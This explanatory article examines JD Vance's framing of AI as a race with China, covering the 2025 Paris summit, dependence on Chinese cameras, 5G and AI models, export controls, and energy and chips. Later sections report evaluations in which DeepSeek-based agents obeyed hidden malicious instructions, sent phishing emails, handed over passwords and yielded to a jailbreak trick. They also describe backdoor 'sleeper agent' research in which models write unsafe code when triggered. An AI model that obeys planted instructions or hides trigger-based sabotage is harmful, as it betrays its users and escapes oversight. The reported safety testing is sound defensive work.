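# JD Vance on AI as a race between the United States and authoritarian China

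## What did Vance say in Paris about America, AI and authoritarian states?

JD Vance, a former venture capitalist and then Republican senator from Ohio, has been vice president of the United States since January 2025. Since February 2025 he has argued that the United States must lead the world in artificial intelligence, that countries which buy subsidized technology from authoritarian states become dependent on them, and that energy and chips will decide which country leads. He has also cited China when interviewers asked him about pausing or regulating AI.

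This is a kind of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one side wins and the other loses. Politicians often use it to argue against safety-first policy, which prioritizes limiting or testing AI over developing it quickly. Vance resists safety-first policy too, but the race with China is only one of several reasons he has given. His speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, his first major policy speech as vice president, is the place to start sorting out those reasons.

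### The summit

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February, with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-host. It was the third summit in a series that began with Britain's 2023 meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, still called Paris a "Summit on AI safety" in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), but immediately added that this one was about action. The series was already becoming less about safety when Shivaram (2025) covered it for the American broadcaster NPR, so Vance did not change the subject on his own.

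The mood at the summit was nervous. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a chatbot that reportedly matched ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost, and investors had cut billions of dollars from the market value of Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips. The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race* (2025) recounted that DeepSeek cast doubt on the idea that the United States was too far ahead to catch. A French official who had helped organise the summit told the newspaper that some players wanted to convey that it was "game over", but that the news from China showed otherwise.

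China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi Jinping's special representative. Zhang spoke on the Monday, the day before Vance, and offered to work with other countries to develop AI, keep it secure and share the results, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). At the official dinner that evening, Vance left the room just before Zhang spoke, according to a French analysis in Worldcrunch.

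The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 58 countries, including China, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The declaration contained no safety rules for the United States to reject. It set out broad priorities, such as wider access to AI, trustworthy systems and sustainability, and commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings for their work on safety. It also aimed to avoid market concentration, a concern close to one that Vance raised the same morning. Worldcrunch attributed the American refusal to vocabulary that the Trump administration disliked and, more fundamentally, to a different view of the world. The British prime minister's spokesman said only that the country signs what it judges to be in its national interest.

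### The speech

Vance took the stage at 10:50 and spoke for about fifteen and a half minutes. A time-stamped transcript of his *Remarks* (2025) shows which arguments he made together and which he made separately.

Twenty-one seconds into his speech, Vance said he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the summit series' original name. He said conferences on new technology tended to be too self-conscious and too risk averse, and that AI called for the opposite. Restricting AI now, he argued, would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. He gave both reasons within the first minute and a half, and neither concerned a foreign rival.

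He then listed four points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the "partner of choice" for foreign governments and businesses as they took up the technology.
- Excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
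- The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path". AI would make people more productive and would never replace them.

Vance supported the first point with a claim about the AI stack, the layers that an AI system needs, from chips and data centers to models and applications. He said the United States had all of it, including advanced semiconductor design, "frontier algorithms" and applications. He did not list chip manufacturing, but in the next sentence he promised that the administration would ensure the most powerful AI systems were built in America with chips designed and made there. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Vance called compute "integral" to advancing AI.

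Vance spent about the next three minutes of the speech on European regulation. He said America did not want to go it alone, but its partners needed rules that fostered AI instead of strangling it, and he urged "our European friends" in particular to view AI with optimism. He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment and cited an estimate that the United States would receive over half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. He complained that the European Union's Digital Services Act burdened American companies with massive rules on taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He also said the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's privacy law, imposed endless compliance costs on small firms, and that some had blocked European users as a result. Washington, he said, "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more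 pressure on American technology companies.

Vance then turned to energy. He said the AI industry needed reliable power and good semiconductors, yet too many friends of the United States were deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids. Seven minutes in, he delivered the speech's most famous line, that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Countries would win it, he said, by building, from power plants to chip factories. "Won" is the language of a race, but Vance mentioned no opponent in this part of the speech. He criticized allies for their energy policy, then spoke warmly of an industry rooted in the "world of atoms", with its factories, doctors and nurses, and of a new industrial revolution on a par with the steam engine.

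Vance next said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety regulations, he said, leaders ought to ask whether the rules would benefit their people or the incumbent. Of everything he said in Paris, this bears most directly on safety rules. The worry is reasonable, since a large firm can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a startup can. But he named no company or rule, and a rule that suits an incumbent may still protect the public. As he stated it, his argument is a reason to look hard at who bears the cost of a safety rule, but not much of a reason to have none. He then charged that governments, businesses and nonprofits had pushed "ahistorical social agendas" through AI, and reminded his audience of image generators that had drawn George Washington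 as black.

Vance did not reach authoritarian states until ten minutes into his speech. He said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech. Some authoritarian regimes, he said, had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their military intelligence, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the administration would block such efforts, guard American AI and chips against theft, and work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities" that threatened everyone. He then warned the buyers in the room that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and gave security cameras and 5G equipment as examples of cheap, subsidized exports.

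The passage lasts well under two minutes and begins three minutes after the line about hand-wringing. In it, Vance asks countries to be careful about whom they buy from and whom they let near their chips. He does not say that America must do without safety rules because a rival will. Quoting the two lines together, as though the second explained the first, implies a link that Vance had not yet made.

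After discussing American workers, Vance closed with a story. The day before, his hosts had let him hold a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said it made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He compared AI to such weapons and said that if the countries present held themselves back, they would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American Founders had begun.

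Comparing AI to a sword implies that the danger depends entirely on who holds it, which leads naturally to seeing AI as a race. But much of the debate on AI safety is about the risk that the system itself may act against the wishes of the people using it, which a sword cannot do. Vance did not discuss this risk. In the last half minute, he added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", but that "focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

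### Why everyone heard "China"

Vance did not name China in Paris, but almost all his listeners thought he meant it. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, told other reporters that the vice president had issued several warnings to China "without naming China". The Agence France-Presse report in The Standard, *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation*, called the passage a thinly veiled shot at China, and *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, described him as "hinting at China".

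They had good grounds. Zhang had offered the world cooperation on AI the day before, and Garver (2025), in *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI*, observed that Vance appeared to be warning other nations against exactly that. Several governments were restricting access to DeepSeek because of where it stored its users' data. Macron had just said he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China.

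### First reactions

Vance's American supporters liked the speech for somewhat different reasons. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* the same day. It praised his rejection of European caution and warned that if heavy rules crippled Western technology companies, autocratic governments such as China's would fill the void. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce three weeks later, also welcomed Vance's turn from safety to opportunity and apparently accepted nearly all of his case against regulation, but did not mention China. The Chamber was concerned about rules under discussion in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia.

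Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to ensure that democracies controlled AI and to prepare for the security threats it posed, The Standard reported. He wanted both democratic leadership in AI and more attention to safety. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University told Garver that AI firms needed data and markets overseas, and therefore needed shared rules.

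The Europeans pushed back, though less hard than the headlines suggested. Speaking shortly after Vance, Macron said "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* described this as an apparent rebuff. According to DW, Vance left after his own speech and missed Macron's closing address, in which Macron argued that without regulation people would come to distrust AI and reject it. Von der Leyen insisted that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to cut red tape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Sanger noted that when she met Vance that afternoon, she praised the optimism of his speech and did not address the rest.

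Macron and von der Leyen also described AI as a race. Macron said "We're in the race" and offered Europe as a "third way" between America and China. Von der Leyen told the summit that the AI race was "far from being over", as Khatsenkova (2025) reported for Euronews, and announced a €200 billion investment plan. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reported that €50 billion of this was public money and that companies had pledged the rest. It concluded that competition had displaced safety as the main concern of Europe's leaders too. Vance differed from the two Europeans in his hostility to European rules and his warning about authoritarian partners.

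On 12 February a reporter from Agence France-Presse asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about Vance's remarks on authoritarian regimes. Guo replied mildly that China took the safety and security of AI seriously, wanted the technology to be open-source, and opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and "overstretching the concept of national security". The ministry published the transcript as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025). Garver quotes Guo using almost the same words on 10 February, the day before Vance spoke. Guo also presented China's signature on the declaration, which the United States had refused to sign, as proof of China's positive attitude to global governance of AI.

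### "We should seek to dominate them"

Five weeks later, on 18 March 2025, Vance spoke to technology founders and investors at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington, and this time he named China. He summed up his Paris message as a call not to be afraid of AI. He said Americans in particular should not fear productive new technologies and added, "In fact, we should seek to dominate them" (Vance, 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*). In the official transcript of the Paris speech, he promises leadership and partnership. The word "dominate" was new, although Sanger had already used it to describe the Paris speech.

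Most of the speech tried to reconcile two camps among Trump's supporters, the technology optimists and the populists who fear for workers' jobs. Vance called himself a proud member of both tribes. He brought up China while discussing shipbuilding, saying that the United States now built about five commercial ships a year, or 0.1 percent of the world's output, while China built more than all other countries combined. He thought a regime like China's would obviously use AI "to advance their own interests and further undermine the interests of their rivals". He said this was why "we've got to be tech-forward", and immediately added, "Yes, there are concerns. Yes, there are risks."

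Vance now treats China's ambition as a reason to press on with AI despite its risks, a link he did not make in Paris. The shipyards are an odd example to use, though, because he blamed their decline mainly on globalization, not on safety rules. He said American leaders had assumed that rich countries could keep designing products while others made them, but the countries that made them "got better at the low end of the value chain" and then caught up at the high end as well. Cheap labor, at home and overseas, had also let American firms avoid innovating, he argued. He complained of overregulation too, but only in general terms. If this history applies to AI, it is mostly a reason to build factories and power plants at home, and Vance did tell his audience that whoever wants to lead in AI has "got to be leading in energy production".

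## Does buying subsidized Chinese technology make a country dependent on Beijing?

Vance's warning to foreign buyers in Paris lasted about a minute, and he did not explain how a cheap camera becomes a political liability. An authoritarian partner, he said, "seeks to infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure". To this he added a Silicon Valley saying, which the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives as "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

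1. An authoritarian state subsidizes its companies, which can then undercut their competitors.
2. A foreign buyer takes the bargain and builds the product into its information infrastructure.
3. Replacing the product becomes slow and expensive.
4. The supplier answers to a government that can use it to spy on the buyer or to cut the buyer off.
5. The low price therefore hides a larger cost, which the buyer pays later.

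Vance named no companies, but for his two examples the obvious candidates are Hikvision and Dahua (security cameras) and Huawei and ZTE (5G).

### Cameras and phone networks

China does subsidize its technology companies, but the size of the subsidies depends on what one counts. The Wall Street Journal estimated in December 2019 that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of this was loans, credit lines and similar financing from state lenders, and another $25 billion was tax relief. Loans have to be repaid, so the subsidy in them is only the discount on what a commercial bank would have charged. Huawei replied that its grants were small and nothing unusual. ZTE also had state credit, including a $15 billion line from the China Development Bank in 2009. A state-owned defense electronics group controls Hikvision, while Dahua began as a private company.

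The third step is well supported for 5G. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, recalled that the House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying from the two companies because their equipment was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" the equipment. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020, less than half of what the carriers needed, and provided the rest only in December 2024. The largest American carriers had bought almost nothing from Huawei, so a country that had used Huawei equipment nationwide would have far more to replace.

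In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister in charge, told Parliament that this and earlier restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Early 5G networks ran on top of 4G ones, and radios from different makers did not work together easily, so an operator that changed its 5G supplier often had to replace older equipment too.

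But Britain was responding to a decision made in Washington rather than to anything Beijing had done. In January 2020 ministers decided to keep Huawei but cap its share of the less sensitive parts of the network at 35 percent. In May the United States tightened its export controls, the rules on which technology may be sold or supplied abroad, and to whom. Huawei lost access to chips made with American tools, and Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. ZTE's customers had a similar scare in 2018, when Washington barred American firms from supplying the company and it had to suspend its main operations within weeks. In both cases the Chinese supplier proved unreliable because the United States interrupted the supply.

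Cameras are much easier to replace, because an owner can swap them one at a time and most follow common technical standards. In November 2022 Britain told its departments to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites and to keep existing ones off their core networks. Australia counted more than 900 Chinese-made devices in government buildings in 2023 and began removing them. Neither country had to rebuild anything, so the third step is weak for cameras, one of Vance's two examples.

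### What Beijing can demand, and what it has done

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Huawei gave American regulators a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law could not force it to plant spyware, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company would refuse. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that Beijing did not ask companies to spy on other countries and never would. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, has argued that the law's wording hardly matters, because the Chinese state can pressure a company even without a statute. This seems right, and it makes the assurances hard to rely on. A Chinese company that received a secret order could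 not challenge it in an independent court.

The best-documented case of spying comes from the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers there had sent their contents to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Beijing called the report absurd, and Huawei, which had supplied much of the equipment, denied any part in a leak. In 2020 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had been stealing footage from the building's security cameras. Vance was warning about this kind of spying, but neither report established that a manufacturer had built a back door into its products, and hackers can steal footage from cameras made in any country.

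Governments have mostly discussed what Huawei could do rather than what it has done. British engineers examined the company's code at a dedicated center from 2010 onward, and in 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious, systematic defects. Britain's cyber security agency did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. In the Netherlands, an internal report from 2010 found that Huawei staff could have listened in on calls on the KPN network. KPN said it had never found evidence that they did.

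The record on cameras is similar. In 2021 a security researcher found a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of many Hikvision models, but said it was definitely not a back door ordered by the Chinese government. Hikvision says it cannot pass its customers' footage to anyone. Careless engineering is still a good reason not to buy a camera, but it isn't the reason Vance gave.

No government has published evidence that Beijing used Huawei or ZTE equipment to shut down a foreign network, but Beijing has shown that it will use other kinds of dependence. In April 2025, in retaliation for American tariffs, China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some car factories abroad had to stop work. A government choosing a network that it will run for fifteen years has to consider what the supplier's state might do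 in a crisis, and a clean record in peacetime offers little assurance about that. So the fourth step is reasonable as a judgment of risk, as long as nobody presents it as a history of what Huawei has done.

### Does the analogy carry over to AI?

It depends on how the buyer gets the model. With a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the user's data goes to the provider. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the trained parameters, or weights, and can run the model on their own computer. DeepSeek offers both, which causes a lot of confusion.

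DeepSeek's app fits Vance's warning closely. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, alleges that the app siphons data back to China. The data includes users' chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and Chinese law applies to it once it is on Chinese servers. The app is also free, so the saying that the user is the product applies. DeepSeek can change the answers or withdraw the service whenever it likes. The third step is weak here, since a person can delete an app in seconds. A company that has built its software around the service would have more work to do, but far less than replacing a phone network.

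American companies mostly run Chinese models on servers in the United States. The two House committees examined three of these companies: Airbnb, the food delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb told investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. The committees accepted that users' data is much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers. Vance's saying does not hold for Airbnb, which does not pay for the product but does not send its customers' messages to Alibaba either.

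Censorship, by contrast, comes with the downloaded model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, measured how often models agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did so about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's censorship appears to be in the model's weights, so running it locally does not remove the censorship. This matters little for a model that sorts refund requests, which will rarely have to discuss Taiwan, but a ministry that put such a model in its schools would have good reason to worry.

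Buyers also take on the technology's security flaws. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they were given. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. The same DeepSeek model also complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

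The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took this as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests do not support so broad a claim. They found weak defenses, which any criminal can exploit, but no hidden channel to Beijing. They are even weaker evidence about foreign AI in general, since CAISI tested no foreign models except DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek has released newer models since then. One result is also in tension with the first step of Vance's argument, because an American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less money.

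A deliberately planted flaw would be more alarming. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the committees' findings, mentions research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. The American security firm CrowdStrike published a result of this kind in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote seriously flawed code about 19 percent of the time, but about 27 percent when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of political training, but deliberate sabotage is possible in principle. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write unsafe code only when the prompt contained a particular year, and that ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. An article on the DoorDash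 inquiry by the Chinese news site Guancha, *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), noted that American critics fear such back doors and "sleeper agents" but that nobody has yet found evidence that they are widespread. A buyer who has the weights can test a model for as long as they like but may never find the trigger.

The chairmen of the two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, believe that what happened with Huawei is happening again. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported for The Record that they expect removal to take years and cost taxpayers billions if Chinese models become entrenched. Britain gave its phone companies more than seven years to remove Huawei equipment, but the chairmen's own evidence suggests that Chinese models would be easier to replace. DoorDash, which had put 25 Chinese model families into significant use, estimated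 that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

The chairmen have a stronger argument about tracing. Chinese models are harder to find than Huawei radios, which an inspector can see by climbing the mast, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognized it. A government that wanted Chinese models out of its hospitals would first have to find out which products contained them. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which looks useful even if one rejects the rest of their case.

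They also argue that Beijing wants this dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the chairmen, state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute help Chinese developers absorb heavy losses. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

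The pressure would be real but limited. Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Beijing could therefore keep the next Qwen from Airbnb, but it could not take back the one Airbnb already has. Models lose value quickly as they age, so Airbnb would then have to look elsewhere. In the ranking the chairmen consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Companies may rely on Chinese models more because good alternatives are scarce than because switching is hard.

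Chinese commentators attributed the inquiry to politics. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, said that Washington feared losing its technological hegemony and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs. DoorDash said that it firmly supported American leadership in AI and wanted the technology to benefit more than the few largest companies.

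### Dependence on America

Vance offered foreign governments an alternative, with the United States as their "partner of choice". In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the American AI stack. It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to assemble complete packages, including chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and other public finance. One stated purpose is to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

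This program does rather badly against the five steps. It uses state finance to make exports more attractive and encourages the buyer to take every layer from one country, which makes switching suppliers harder than it was for a rural carrier with Huawei radios. The risk to the buyer then depends entirely on the fourth step, and on whether the American government would ever spy on its customers or cut them off.

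Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the U.S. National Security Agency was collecting foreigners' communications from American technology companies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires those companies to help when the target is a foreigner abroad. A court must approve the program each year, a check that China lacks, but the court does not approve each foreign target.

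The United States has already cut foreign customers off from American AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, barred "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States," including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Michael Aaron Cody recounts in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Fable 5 was back on 1 July, according to Addington's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

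A foreign company that had built its business on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of an order from Washington. A company running Qwen on its own servers would have been unaffected, so on this one measure the Chinese open-weight model was safer to depend on. Americans lost access too, and the loss lasted only three weeks. Cody argued that the ban was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warned that limits on releasing and exporting American models could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals.

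Foreign buyers also cannot easily tell whether it will happen again. The administration has since written a framework for its dealings with frontier model developers but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, described the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner also found it unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A finance ministry would want to know this before agreeing to buy the American stack.

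Many Europeans had drawn the lesson before June 2026. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness estimated that the European Union relied on foreign countries for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. Supporters of technological sovereignty conclude that Europe should own enough of its chips, cloud services and models to be able to refuse either power. But building a second-best version of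 everything is expensive and could leave Europe further behind.

Vance could fairly answer that depending on the United States is less risky than depending on China. An American company can take its government to court, and in 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Journalists and legislators can expose abuses, and voters can remove the people responsible. For a country that already relies on the United States for its defense, buying American AI adds little to a risk it has accepted. These are good reasons for an ally to prefer an American supplier to a Chinese one, but they are weaker for India or Brazil, and they do not show that buying American avoids dependence.

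Open weights would reduce a country's dependence on Washington just as they reduce dependence on Beijing. Washington could not withdraw an open-weight model as it withdrew Fable 5, because foreign governments could keep running their copies. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, and the House chairmen want a national effort to build better ones. By September 2026 Congress was moving a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported.

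## Why does Vance put power plants and chips first, and who is ahead?

A model that anyone can download still needs chips to run on and electricity to power them. Vance thinks whoever can supply both will lead in AI, and that countries that let their factories and power plants close will fall behind. In Paris he said that AI "cannot take off" unless the world builds the energy infrastructure for it, according to the transcript in Roll Call.

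A large AI data center runs many thousands of specialized chips day and night, and training one frontier model on them can take months. The biggest sites draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A country's total compute is therefore limited by its supply of chips or its supply of electricity, whichever is scarcer, and adding more of the other gains it almost nothing.

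### An old argument about factories

Vance believed most of this before he became vice president. In 2024 Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, collected statements Vance had made as a senator. Vance told CBS that Europe had deindustrialized, and so become weaker, because it "pursued a green energy agenda", which helped China and Russia. He told The New York Times that "military power is downstream of industrial power" and predicted that China, already the stronger industrial country, would have the stronger military in 20 years. He warned that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off so many computer chips that the United States would fall into a depression. He also praised the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

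Vance is about half right about Europe. Mario Draghi's 2024 report found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in April 2023, soon after the worst of an energy crisis. But the crisis began when Russia cut off most of its gas supply to Europe, and it is hard to blame green policy for Europe's dependence on a fossil fuel. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants and exported a record amount in 2024, and at the Paris summit Macron invited investors to "plug, baby, plug". Yet France still has no AI company on the level of OpenAI or Anthropic, which is awkward for Vance because it shows that reliable power is not enough.

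### What Vance told Michael Knowles

On 30 June 2026 the conservative commentator Michael Knowles released an interview with Vance, which The Daily Wire's *I've Never Said This In An Interview Before* (2026) lists as episode 2005 of his show. Some foreign outlets then reported that Vance had admitted China was ahead of the United States in AI. Звезда's *Вэнс*, an article from the Russian military's television channel, ran under a headline to that effect, as did UZA's *Jey Di Vens Xitoyning SI sohasidagi ustunligini tan oldi* (2026), from Uzbekistan's state news agency.

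The quotation under the Russian headline is far narrower than the headline itself. In the channel's translation, Vance says the Chinese are ahead in AI in only one respect: they are not afraid to build new generating capacity, and Americans are. He adds that the environmental movement will collide with reality on this, and that American data centers will be the first victims if AI companies fail to understand it. A translation is a poor guide to his exact words, but the word "only" reverses the headline's meaning. In *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision In Interview With Michael Knowles*, written for Knowles's own outlet, Berkemeyer reported that Vance wanted America to remain competitive with China and to keep AI from doing social harm. The article does not mention Vance conceding that China had taken the lead.

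The narrow version also fits Vance's earlier statements. In an interview with radio host Glenn Beck, apparently in May 2025, he put the American lead in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent at "probably 12 months, maybe two years", according to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. That July, in the All-In podcast's *Winning the AI Race*, he told the hosts that America still had the best hardware and software but could not become complacent. He said that if America regulated itself "to death" and China caught up, Americans should blame their own leaders and not the Chinese.

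President Trump is more confident than Vance. "We're leading China in AI by a lot", he told a New York radio station on 25 August 2026, in an interview quoted in *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data Centers* (Johnson, 2026). That conflicts with Vance's remark to Beck that "no one who says we're way ahead should be believed", though it is consistent with China leading only in building power plants.

### China builds power faster

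Vance is right that China is adding generating capacity faster than the United States. China added about 540 gigawatts in 2025, based on totals from its National Energy Administration. The United States added 53 gigawatts that year, its most since 2002, and the US Energy Information Administration said developers planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026.

The ten-to-one ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because about four fifths of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce their full output only part of the time. Consumption is a better guide. China used roughly 500 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The International Energy Agency estimated that all US data centers used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024, less than half of China's increase.

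Vance's explanation, that environmentalism stops a country from building power, is weaker, because China is building nearly every kind of power source. Liu (2026), in *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge*, reported that the country was using its wind, solar and battery resources to expand its data centers and offer them cheaper, more reliable power. China also brought nearly 80 gigawatts of coal plants into service in 2025, which supports Vance's point that data centers need electricity at night and in calm weather. But Vance cast the tie-breaking Senate vote in July 2025 for a tax law that ends credits for new wind and solar projects early, although solar panels and batteries made up most of the power capacity American developers were planning to add.

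American opposition to data centers is not mainly environmental either. Rosen (2026), in *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers*, found unease among rural residents of Republican states and some Republican politicians. Vance himself gave a different explanation on 31 August, two months after the Knowles interview. He told reporters that "probably 99 percent" of the backlash came from places where a data center meant higher electricity bills, according to Grabien's *VP Vance*. He wanted companies to build power plants along with their data centers and put power back into the grid. If they did, he said in remarks carried by PBS, he didn't think data centers would be very controversial. This is more practical than blaming environmentalists, but a company that builds its own gas plant still has to wait for turbines, which manufacturers have been selling years in advance.

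### China lacks chips

China has abundant energy but is limited by chips. Fox News' *US adversary turns up the heat on America’s AI lead* (2026) described how "East Data, West Computing", a state program that puts data centers in China's energy-rich west, was expanding quickly but faced a major chip constraint. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing with the same electricity.

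Epoch's figure compares only two sites. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States as a whole has roughly seven times as much compute as China.

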